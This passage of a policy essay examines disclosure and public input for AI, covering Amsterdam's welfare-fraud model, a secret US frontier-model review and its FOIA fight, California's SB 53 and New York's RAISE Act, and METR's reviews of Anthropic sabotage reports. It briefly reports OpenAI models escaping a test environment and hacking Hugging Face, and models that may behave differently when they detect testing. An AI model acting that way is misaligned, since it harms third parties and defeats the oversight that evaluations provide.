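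Amsterdam handled Lighthouse Reports' request unusually well. It immediately gave the journalists the code and documents, and later ran their own tests on applicants' data that privacy law prevented it from sharing. The journalists received only totals for each group and had to trust the city to report them accurately, and the city could not reproduce all of its earlier results. Even so, a participation council with a statistician could use the same arrangement during development, when the city might still change the model in response to the results.

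### Whether the people consulted represent those affected

At the end of 2024 about 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare, and the Participation Council had at most 15 members, some of whom were advocates rather than recipients. Organisations that speak for a group may also have their own priorities, or may be the only ones with staff free to attend weekday meetings.

Data & Society's *Measuring Justice* accepts much of this criticism. It warns that researchers can treat a few people as proxies for a whole community, overlook disagreements within it, or repeatedly ask the same advocacy groups for unpaid work. It also warns that its own lab could appear to approve a harmful system. Wagemakers and Hielkema (2022), in *Rekenkamer kritisch*, report that Amsterdam's audit office found that officials strikingly often consulted organisations instead of residents and seldom explained why.

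In San José, the people with the most to lose were those living in vehicles, but the lab heard mainly from residents working for immigrant rights. These residents usefully anticipated the danger to people in vehicles, but they were less likely to know, for example, whether someone living in a van would accept a visit from an outreach worker or move the van to avoid the cameras.

In Openresearch.amsterdam's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI*, Amsterdam replies that recipients and their representatives were "expert stakeholders" who knew the policy area and would feel the effects. A small group, unlike a large survey, can also study a system over months. To improve the choice of groups, Data & Society's outreach plan asks officials to choose at least three, starting with people not already involved in decisions about technology, and to look for organisations with a direct relationship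 to the people they serve. But it prefers organisations with full-time staff, which will tend to exclude the newest and poorest ones.

How representative a consulted group needs to be depends on how officials use its response. If one council member notices that the model counts age against people, her objection is equally sound whether she speaks for 35,000 recipients or only for herself. But if the council had approved Smart Check, that would have been weak evidence that other recipients consented. Officials can act on a small group's objection after checking whether it is right, but they should be much slower to announce that "the community" supports a system.

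Amsterdam has since combined the two approaches for cars that scan its streets. In August 2023 a city team surveyed residents about the use of images from these cars. In 2024 it set up a citizen panel that works alongside officials and experts throughout the development of the image-recognition software. The survey reaches only people who have signed up to answer the city's questions, but it gives the team some idea of whether a small panel's concerns are unusual.

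## The unpublished US framework for reviewing frontier models

Amsterdam residents could at least read the city's account of Smart Check in a public register. The US government has published no such account of how it reviews frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, before their release. It finished a framework for these reviews by 1 August 2026 and went through it with selected companies. On 30 October it refused to give any part of the text to an organisation that had sued for it.

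People outside the process therefore don't know exactly which models officials examine, who may use those models before everyone else, or what law the officials rely on. They can read only the executive order that started the process.

### What the executive order set up

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. Section 3 of the order, in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

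1. Several agencies develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities", and decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, makes the determination.
2. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building is covered.
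3. If it is, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer choose those partners together, and the partners get to use the model early.

The order sets no limit on how long the partners have the model to themselves, so everyone else could wait well over a month.

The partners' early access has a sensible purpose. A model that is good at finding software flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and a water company that gets it a few weeks early can repair its systems before criminals have the same tool. The order also lists rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities among the operators that could receive cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. A hospital that isn't chosen would have good reason to object, but the order provides no way to apply or complain,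 and no public notice or comment. Under its final section, the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capabilities. A model could put call-centre staff out of work or give patients bad advice, and neither effect would make it a covered model under the order.

Developers take part voluntarily. Under Section 3(c), Section 3 cannot be read as authorising a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for new models. The clause limits only what Section 3 authorises and does not change the government's powers under other laws.

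### The suspension of two models in June

Ten days after the order, the government used one of those other powers. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit that later sued for the framework, describes what happened in a court brief, *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). On 12 June the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security gave Anthropic ninety minutes to comply with a directive. As a result, Anthropic suspended access to its models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 worldwide. The bureau relied on export-control law, which it had not previously used to control access to a model.

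Access to Mythos 5 returned first for a group of "trusted partners" whose names the government did not disclose. The bureau lifted the controls entirely on 30 June. At about the same time, without a public order, OpenAI agreed to the government's request to limit its forthcoming models to partners the government had vetted. Amrith Ramkumar of the Wall Street Journal told Sy (2026) on 16 June that the hands-off approach from earlier in the year was "sort of gone", and that fear of Chinese access to such tools was a big part of the debate.

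Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the United States on 23 June. Customers are affected as much as the developer, because a firm that has built its product on a model loses that product when the model goes offline. Anthropic had only ninety minutes' warning, so its customers can't have had more. The suit has already made some facts public, and Protect Democracy cites Legion's complaint in its account of the directive.

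Earlier cases mostly involved people who wanted to stop or change a system. With frontier models, some people will bear the effects of a release and others those of a delay, and a hospital could easily be in both groups. An attacker might use a new model to shut down the hospital's computers, while early access to the same model might help its staff find the weak points first. In either case, the hospital would need to know the rules of the review.

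The June directive also makes it harder to judge how voluntary the framework is. A developer deciding whether to hand over a model could reasonably wonder whether refusing might lead to a directive against it. No public evidence shows that officials have linked directives to refusals, and a published framework could easily settle the question.

### What outsiders have learned about the framework

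A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, and that the administration was talking to "many more" companies. On 4 August, officials went over the text in Washington with a group that included OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, according to Forlini (2026). Fortune (2026) reported two days later that the companies at the meeting had agreed to the arrangement.

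The government consulted the three developers, whose models it would review, early enough for them to influence the text. According to *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026), smaller companies and those that publish their models were generally left out.

In Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), people briefed on the meetings describe a covered model as closed-source, with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, and say the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Protect Democracy's brief adds, from the same reporting, that the developer's employees would have restricted access to the model during the 30 days. The model would sit in a high-security environment that logged each use, and officials from several parts of the administration would review it.

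The framework reportedly leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run. People who fear cyberattacks might object strongly to that, because a developer cannot recall an open model once others have copied it. But their objection may already be out of date. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (2026), published only a day after the first reports, says the administration was considering including them.

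Leaks like these are a poor basis for a challenge because officials can say that the source misunderstood or that a later draft is different, and outsiders can't check. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that allied governments also had to guess.

### Twelve weeks of requests

On 7 August Protect Democracy sent nearly identical requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) to four offices: the Office of the National Cyber Director, the Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Bureau of Industry and Security, and the Treasury. It asked about the framework and about GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which the government and AI companies coordinate the finding and fixing of software flaws. For each, it wanted three things:

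- the complete text of the rules or terms;
- records identifying the companies taking part or considered for it;
- records identifying the legal authority for it.

The requests did not ask for test results, and a complete answer would not have revealed how well any model can break into a computer or which attacks the NSA tries. Protect Democracy (2026) also asked the agencies to release whatever they could separate from exempt material, and to list and justify anything they withheld.

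The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office said the request had to be submitted another way. The other two did not acknowledge the requests within the ten days the law allows for deciding whether to expedite them. On 1 September the organisation sued all four and asked for an injunction requiring them to release the records, or give reasons for withholding them, by the end of the month.

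It chose that date partly because the legal protections under which companies share information through GOLD EAGLE were due to expire on 30 September unless Congress extended them. Those protections are in the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015. In its complaint, Protect Democracy (2026) argued that the value of the records "is measured in weeks".

Eight days later, 28 organisations wrote to the president asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the letter, and the signatories ranged from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen. They accepted that there might be legitimate reasons to withhold some portions, but wanted the standards, requirements, structure and operational details made public. They warned that sharing the text only with the largest companies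 could help those companies entrench themselves. The National Fair Housing Alliance and the National Association of Voice Actors also signed. Their members have strong reasons to worry about AI, but few of those reasons concern cyberattacks. If the framework were published, they might learn that the review doesn't cover their concerns at all.

The science office sent 132 pages in mid-September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) shows page after page of grey redactions. Marcus could learn little except that the office's director, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, took part in the discussions.

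The two sides then reached an agreement in September, but the government still declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2 November). The AI news blog Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) summarises the government's letter of 30 October and the accompanying index. By then the organisation had narrowed its request to the text of the framework, the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the names of the trusted partners and the legal authority. The government found 30 records totalling 60 pages and withheld every page.

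| Withheld records | Pages | FOIA exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July 2026 | 7 | 1 (national security), 3 (secrecy under another law), 5 (privileged communications) |
| Draft executive order on AI security, dated 24 May 2026 | 7 | 5 |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners, 25 June to 17 September 2026 | 46 | 1, 3, 4 (confidential commercial information) |

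The index is the most informative document the government has released about the framework, but it lists no terms for GOLD EAGLE. The rules take up only seven pages, which may explain why people who have seen them complain of missing definitions. By 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, officials were already telling developers which partners they had cleared for a covered model, so they were choosing who got early access before they had finished the rules.

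Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by 6 November. A ruling for the organisation would help with future models but would come too late for those already reviewed. Twelve weeks passed between the requests and the refusal, almost enough time for three consecutive 30-day reviews. That is not especially slow for FOIA. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*, a simple request to the Department of Education took 171 days on average in the latest annual figures.

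### Who said they needed the text

An organisation that wants an injunction has to show what harm a delay would do. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) lists declarations from people outside the organisation, including an editor and a state senator. The brief uses them to argue that each group had decisions that could not wait.

Justin Hendrix edits Tech Policy Press, a publication about technology and government. In his declaration, filed by Protect Democracy (2026), he states that the governance of frontier AI is among its central subjects, and that many of his readers are professionally responsible for technology policy and use its reporting in their work. But he has to begin his description of the review with what he understands from "public reporting and government statements". He can report that the rules exist and are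 disputed, but not whether a particular complaint about them is right.

Josh Becker is a state senator in California. The brief describes a legislature about to vote on AI standards its members had drafted without seeing the federal framework. They could not check whether those standards would repeat the federal review, contradict it or leave the same gap. Congress had a similar problem with GOLD EAGLE, because it had to decide whether to renew legal protections for a programme whose terms had not been published.

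For founders and investors, the brief's argument is about commitments they can't reverse. A start-up that signs a year's contracts expecting a new model in March would want to know whether a review could delay the release, and whether its own model might one day count as "state-of-the-art". Before the August meeting, Senate Democrats went further and blamed the lack of clear rules for American companies' growing use of Chinese models, according to another Fortune article (2026). That claim is harder to accept, because the same article describes the Chinese models as cheaper, which would attract customers under any rules.

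The brief also mentions independent evaluators who want to study the same vulnerabilities as the government. They could use the framework to see which questions officials were already asking and work on others.

The plaintiff chose these witnesses and needed them to stress urgency, so their claims should be discounted somewhat. Their needs are still specific enough to be believable, and most are modest. A founder needs the timetable and some idea of the threshold, a legislator needs the scope, and a power grid operator needs to know how to become a partner. A two-page public summary might have met half of these needs in August. The witnesses would also pass the information on. Few patients of a rural hospital will read a federal framework, but they may read a news story about whether their hospital qualifies for early access.

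### The government's reasons for secrecy

The government has a reasonable case for withholding some of this, most clearly the benchmark, which the order classifies. If the NSA's test tasks were public, attackers could see what new models might help them do. Developers could also train a model to do well on the tests, or badly enough to escape review.

The list of trusted partners is also sensitive. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the government's index, the partners come from confidential customer lists that the cyber director's office received for national security purposes. A competitor would want to see such a list, and a foreign intelligence service could use it to learn which organisations hold an unreleased model that might be worth stealing. Developers take part voluntarily, so they might also share less if the government published what they handed over.

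The letter claims that disclosing the framework itself could reasonably be expected to cause "grave damage" to national security. This is harder to reconcile with what officials said earlier. In August an unnamed White House official defended the secrecy by saying that the government would not "broadcast" things "to everyone" merely because they were unclassified. The order requires a classified benchmark but does not require the framework to be classified, and officials had gone through the text with companies. Without an explanation, outsiders can't tell whether the official was speaking loosely or all or part of the text was classified later.

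The claim of privilege has a similar weakness. Part of Exemption 5 protects advice and drafts that officials exchange before they decide, so that they can speak frankly. But the White House had called the framework complete, and officials were selecting partners for a covered model. The Daily Signal reports that defenders of the secrecy also cite the document's "evolving nature", but agencies often publish rules that are in force and later amend them. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, who filed his own request, told the outlet that the cyber director's office and the agencies implementing the order have no executive privilege.

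On legal authority, the government has identified only the draft order from May, which includes a discussion with the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. It has a fair argument for keeping its lawyers' advice confidential, but it could name the statute it relies on without releasing any advice. If it thinks a voluntary programme needs no statute, it could say so, and opponents could then dispute whether the programme is voluntary in practice.

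The government's weakest claim is that it cannot release any part of the records. FOIA requires agencies to release whatever they can reasonably separate from the exempt material, and the letter says there is nothing they can separate. That is hard to believe of all seven pages of the framework, some of which presumably restate the published order. The government may still win, since judges are usually reluctant to overrule officials on national security.

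### Secret rules and secret results

Neil Chilson, who heads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told The Daily Signal that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark, but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The coalition took much the same position a month later.

Suppose that the benchmark consists of 100 simulated attacks and a model is covered if it completes 70 of them. Both numbers are invented. Publishing the attacks would be dangerous, and publishing the number 70 might help a developer stop just short of it. But the government could keep both secret and still publish:

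- who sets the threshold and who can change it;
- what happens to a model that crosses it, and how long each stage lasts;
- how an operator applies to become a trusted partner, and on what grounds officials decide;
- whether anyone can ask for a second look.

A community bank could then apply for access. A developer could complain that officials had kept its model for 40 days, and a civil society group could argue that the review should cover more than cyberattacks. None of them would need to know any model's score. Residents near Diablo Canyon were in roughly the same position, since they could hold the nuclear regulator to its published rules even though its studies of attacks were secret.

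Secret rules make published results hard to use. If the NSA announced that a model had completed 75 attacks, outsiders couldn't tell whether that should have delayed its release. Secrecy about participants and legal authority also makes it hard to check whether the government is treating companies fairly. Protect Democracy argues that this administration has used its regulatory power to play companies off against one another and has retaliated against AI companies. People could check that suspicion if they had the list of partners and the grounds for choosing them, but they couldn't check it using test scores.

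Even with public rules, someone who thinks a particular model is too dangerous to release needs evidence about that model, and the government has reportedly cut back on publishing it as well. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), tests frontier models with their developers before release and used to share findings with the public. In June the Wall Street Journal reported that CAISI had been told to stop publishing its evaluations. According to Gizmodo, the report linked the instruction to growing concern that advanced models could help people carry out cyberattacks or develop biological weapons.

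On 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House supporting the order's security aims but asking it to let the centre publish its results "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help researchers outside government, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe models. Because his letter concerns results and the lawsuit concerns rules, either could succeed without helping the other.

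The centre still published some assessments. On 17 July NIST (2026) released its assessment of GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. It reported that the model might be more robust than other Chinese open models against attempts to hijack it or talk it out of its safeguards, but warned that people who run it themselves can get around those safeguards. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers another Chinese model, which the centre tested with the British government's AI security institute. NIST's online list of the centre's work also includes Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August, but no evaluation of an American model since the reported instruction.

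These reports show that a government can publicly describe a model's cyber capabilities without publishing instructions for an attack, but they don't prove that it could safely do the same for American models. Anyone can download and test an open Chinese model, so a report on it reveals little. From a report on an unreleased American model, a rival government might learn how far ahead the developer is or where the model's safeguards fail. This concern is much weaker once the developer has released the model and millions of people are using it. The centre's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, had publicly reported a joint pre-deployment evaluation with its British counterpart.

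NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on a draft guide to evaluating "uplift", the extra ability that a model gives its users. The public can therefore help improve the government's general methods for testing models, but the rules for applying a test to a particular model remain secret. For findings about a new American model, people depend mainly on what its developer chooses to publish.

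## What frontier developers publish before release

Developers of frontier models usually publish a system card with each major release. It describes the model's capabilities, the tests the company ran, the risks it found and the safeguards it added. Publication was voluntary in the United States until 1 January 2026, when a California law, SB 53, began requiring developers to publish some of this information.

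The statute lets a developer publish a system card on the day it releases the model, so outsiders can hardly use the card to influence the release. They may still be able to use it to contest a later decision, such as an employer's plan to buy the model for its phone lines.

### What California requires

SB 53 covers models whose training took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), from AGORA's archive of AI laws, puts the heaviest duties on developers that earn more than $500 million a year, counting their affiliates. Each of these companies must write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework". In it, the company explains how it decides, using thresholds it sets itself, whether a model could cause a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, and how it uses outside assessors.

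According to *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment (Ziosi et al., 2026), the law relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence because they hold much of the technical expertise. Public bodies check what the companies say.

With each new or substantially modified model, the developer must publish a transparency report, which can be part of the system card. Every frontier developer has to give:

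- its website and a way for a person to contact it;
- the model's release date, languages and kinds of output, such as text or speech;
- the intended uses;
- any general restrictions or conditions on use.

A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and anything else it did to follow its framework.

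The definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes most of what people might object to. It means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A model that put 100,000 people out of work would not qualify. A model that helped fraudsters steal $10,000 from each of 200,000 small businesses probably would not qualify either, because the $2 billion would be spread over many incidents and people would be directing the thefts.

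The report is due "before, or concurrently with" deployment, which means making the model available to a third party for use. A company can therefore use a model internally for months without publishing the report. It must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months, but those summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

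The definition could also make some reports due earlier. If a hospital gets early access as a "trusted partner" in the federal review and uses the model to repair its systems, that looks like deployment. The developer would then have to publish its report before the general release, perhaps several weeks before. It might argue that its partners were mainly evaluating the model, which the law exempts.

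### Redactions and summaries

A developer may redact what it publishes where necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe the nature of the redaction and the reason for it, as far as secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. A reader might therefore learn that the developer removed two paragraphs about a biological test because they would help someone make a weapon.

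The residents near Diablo Canyon got similar explanations and could have challenged the deletions, but SB 53 gives readers no procedure for challenging a developer's redactions. The law's requirement that developers keep the unredacted text for five years helps mainly in a later investigation, when officials could compare it with the published version.

SB 53 requires summaries of the risk assessments, so a developer can also leave an awkward result out of a summary, which is simpler than redacting it. This carries a legal risk, because the law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless the company made them in good faith and they were reasonable. But an outsider who has only the summary would find it hard to show that it is misleading.

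### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's version, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). The law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) that the governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026.

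The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's rules on transparency reports and redactions almost word for word. A call-centre worker or software volunteer would learn nothing more from a report written for New York. The act is stricter in other ways:

| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| The framework must describe | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail" how it "handles" each topic |
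| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe it happened |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Large developers must also file a statement with a new state office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. A privately held company has to name everyone who owns 5 per cent or more of it. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that the office has opened registration and that the attorney general announced an enforcement unit on 17 November. Affected people will depend on that unit for enforcement, because the RAISE Act gives them no right to sue over a violation.

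*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, reports that Illinois has enacted a law of the same type. It argues that mandatory transparency is the right place to start because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to fix technical tests in a statute, but a weaker reason to leave out subjects that change slowly, such as who will bear the effects of a model and what they can do about them.

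The European Union relies more on its regulator. Developers who sign its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI write a model report for the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. They normally submit it before putting the model on the market. The report covers the risks, tests and safeguards, and the company's reasons for going ahead. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a repost of the Carnegie summary, mentions that signatories also commit to describing how they intend the model to behave.

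The public gets at most a summary, and only where publishing one is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore learn more than a Californian reader, and sooner, while a European call-centre worker may learn nothing from the process. The AI Act's rights assessments have the same weakness because they also go to a regulator.

### How the Californian law has worked so far

In May 2026, OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires. The framework commits the company to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, OpenAI would assign the model to one of three tiers, which would determine the precautions the company had to take.

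The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has not done this. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company's system cards for three releases contained no tiers and no sections matching the four categories. The releases were a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in early September. OpenAI had instead tested GPT-5.6 and Astra against an older internal policy, its Preparedness Framework. According to the Midas Project, that policy does not assess loss of control.

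OpenAI told Fortune it was confident in its compliance. It described the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach and the newer document as an explanation of how its practices meet legal requirements.

The allegation looks fairly strong on loss of control. SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its framework and to summarise the assessments it carries out under that framework. OpenAI seems to have broken the first duty if it did not assess Astra for loss of control, or the second if it did but left the result out of the card. OpenAI has a better answer on cyberattacks, because it tested for them and published a rating, though under another name and on another scale.

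The penalty would be small for OpenAI. Three violations could cost it up to $3 million, which is 0.6 per cent of the $500 million revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and OpenAI earns far more than that. Under New York's scale, three violations could cost $7 million. Publicity may matter more to the company, and the Midas Project could generate it only because SB 53 had made OpenAI put its promises in writing.

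SB 53 did less for people affected by another event that summer. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the internet. The models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models and data, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't apply to the incident.

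This is probably because a "critical safety incident" requires death or injury, harm on the scale of a catastrophic risk, or a model that deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. Most break-ins are far less serious. Even if OpenAI had been required to file a report, the report's contents would have been exempt from public records requests. From January 2027, the state will publish a yearly report that combines and anonymises the incidents, so users of a hacked site may not be able to tell which one was theirs.

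OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but by late August it was asking California to strengthen the law. On 15 November the state's attorney general sued the company. *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), from the California Attorney General's Office, alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. Those allegations concern development and testing, when a developer doesn't yet owe the public a transparency report.

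The Carnegie report takes a favourable view of SB 53, as a first step that should give policymakers better evidence. Ziosi and her colleagues still think that California needs to strengthen its means of evaluating models and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents. They treat some basic matters as unsettled, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. (One of the writers has since joined the state office that receives the incident reports, and another has joined Anthropic.)

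One argument for disclosure, similar to Selbst's defence of impact assessments, is that it helps lawmakers write better rules later. That is reasonable, but a better statute in 2028 won't help someone who could lose her job to a model this winter.

### Two readers of the GPT-6 Astra card

Call-centre workers have a reason to read Astra's system card if their employers might connect the model to a phone line. Volunteers who maintain open-source software do too, since anyone, including attackers, can read their code. The card rates Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level on OpenAI's internal scale, meaning it can carry out advanced attacks by itself. The table shows what each group could do with that rating and with the main items SB 53 requires.

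| Item | Call-centre worker | Open-source volunteer |
|---|---|---|
| Languages and kinds of output | Shows whether the model could talk to her customers | Little use |
| Intended uses and restrictions | Lets her check her employer's plan against the developer's terms | Shows what the terms forbid, though attackers will ignore them |
| "Critical" cyber rating | A reason to ask how her employer would protect customers' accounts | A clear warning that the model could attack her software |
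| Role of outside evaluators | Covers catastrophic risks, so it says little about her job | Shows whether anyone independent took part in the risk assessments |
| A way to contact the developer | Somewhere to send questions, with no duty on the company to answer | The same |

The worker needs much the same call figures as Commonwealth Bank's staff did. OpenAI couldn't supply these for her workplace, because they depend on her employer's customers and on the software built around the model. But a developer could publish more general figures, such as how often a model gives callers the wrong refund policy in a simulation, or how many businesses already use its models to answer the phone, though SB 53 doesn't require it to publish either.

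She may still see the card in time, because her employer has yet to choose a supplier, run a trial and, in France, consult the works council. If the employer's plan conflicts with one of the developer's restrictions, she has an objection that management would find hard to dismiss. But she would first have to know which model her employer was considering, and only her employer can tell her.

The volunteer learns something more urgent but can do less with it. She would want to know what sorts of software the model can break, whether OpenAI's testers found flaws in hers, how the company will keep attackers from using the model, and whether she can use it to check her own code. A developer can comply with SB 53 without answering most of this. The missing risk tier would also have shown her which precautions OpenAI had committed to taking, so she could have asked whether it had taken them.

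Publication on release day is too late for her. Suppose she needs 20 days to find and repair a serious flaw, and her users take another 30 to install the new version. If attackers get the model on the day she reads the card, her users could be exposed for 50 days. A month's notice would reduce that to 20, but only if she could use the model, or see what it had found, during that month. With only a warning, she could do little more than set aside time for the work. She also has no published way to apply for early access through the federal review.

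Neither of them could have commented on a draft. The Midas Project's complaint was in the news within two weeks of Astra's release, but customers were already using the model by then.

### Scores for transparency

The latest independent scores date from December 2025, when *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated 13 companies on what they disclosed about their main models. According to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports on their own models. The researchers prepared the reports on the other six, which included Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI.

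Stanford University's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) reports that 13 AI companies averaged 40 points out of 100 for transparency, significantly lower than the year before. The image company Midjourney and Elon Musk's xAI scored 14 each. They disclosed nothing about their training data, the risks of their models or what they did to reduce those risks. The other 11 companies averaged only about 45, so these two do not explain the low average.

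Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* (2025) attributes the differences between companies mainly to how much each chooses to prioritise transparency, rather than to incentives across the industry. That supports the case for a legal minimum. But the researchers scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 before SB 53 took effect, so the scores can't show whether the law has helped.

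The index measures how much a company discloses, not how safe its model is or whether an affected person could use the information. A developer could gain points for describing its training data and still give a call-centre worker no information she could raise with her employer. She could make more use of the finding that the 13 companies shared little or no information about the social effects of building and deploying their models. SB 53 doesn't fill that gap, because it requires developers to assess only catastrophic risks.

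### Reviewers who see the redacted text

Anthropic also publishes risk reports, in which it argues at length about whether its models could cause a catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has reviewed several of them with access to material that the public can't see.

METR's first review, in October 2025, covered Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. METR (2025) received the redacted and unredacted drafts, then asked for further evidence and got it in writing and in conversation. As a result, Anthropic revised its report and METR revised its review several times. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was very low. People outside the company were already using the two models, so the review could not affect their release.

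METR was more critical of the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic sent METR an unredacted version on 3 March 2026, and METR published its review nine days later (METR, 2026). METR thought the report generally presented its evidence clearly, but found weak reasoning in several places. It disagreed mainly about Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, which it thought might miss problems if the model could tell it was being tested. The review also summarises Anthropic's argument, discusses the redactions and describes METR's methods in an appendix.

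In May METR published two versions of a review of another Anthropic report, on the danger of a model automating AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists some of what it had used:

- a version of the report with five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public one;
- a draft of a review by Anthropic's own staff;
- answers to more than two dozen questions.

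METR tried to mark each place where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, so readers could separate the points they could check from those they had to take on trust. The updated version also took account of changes that Anthropic had not yet made to its public report. METR (2026) expected Anthropic to make those changes, and promised a further review if the final text differed enough to affect its opinion. Until Anthropic published the changes, the public could read METR's opinion but not the revised text it was based on.

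METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), from a separate exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that none of the companies had redacted anything else important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. The residents near Diablo Canyon had no independent body to give them a similar assurance about the regulator's secret studies.

The value of a statement like METR's depends on the reviewer's independence and choice of questions. METR asked about sabotage, automated research and AI agents working inside the companies. Those risks could affect everyone, but METR was not representing any particular group. The call-centre worker and the software volunteer would both have asked about something else. A French works council, by contrast, appoints its own expert and can have that expert examine the jobs at stake.

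Anthropic shared its unredacted reports with METR voluntarily, since SB 53 does not require outside review. A large developer must describe its approach to using third parties and report how far they were involved with each model. It could do both without revealing who chose the reviewer, who paid, or what the reviewer was allowed to see. Readers need those details because a reviewer that depends on a company for access or income has a reason to be gentle. METR's criticism in March is some evidence that it was not gentle with Anthropic.

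The blogger Zvi (2026) writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, could have requested an external review of the August 2026 risk report but did not. He thought it should request one next time.

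## Whether these disclosure rules could work for frontier models

The law requires French employers, US agencies and Canadian departments to make their disclosures, whereas Anthropic chose to show METR its redacted passages. There is a good case for lawmakers to try extending the older rules to the release of frontier models.

Developers know far more about a new model than anyone else. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which helped lead the coalition letter about the secret federal framework, wants the government to set the standards, but it concedes in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026) that "the deepest technical expertise sits with the developers". Outsiders can do little to test a model before its release. Frontier models therefore fit Selbst's conditions for a worthwhile impact assessment well.

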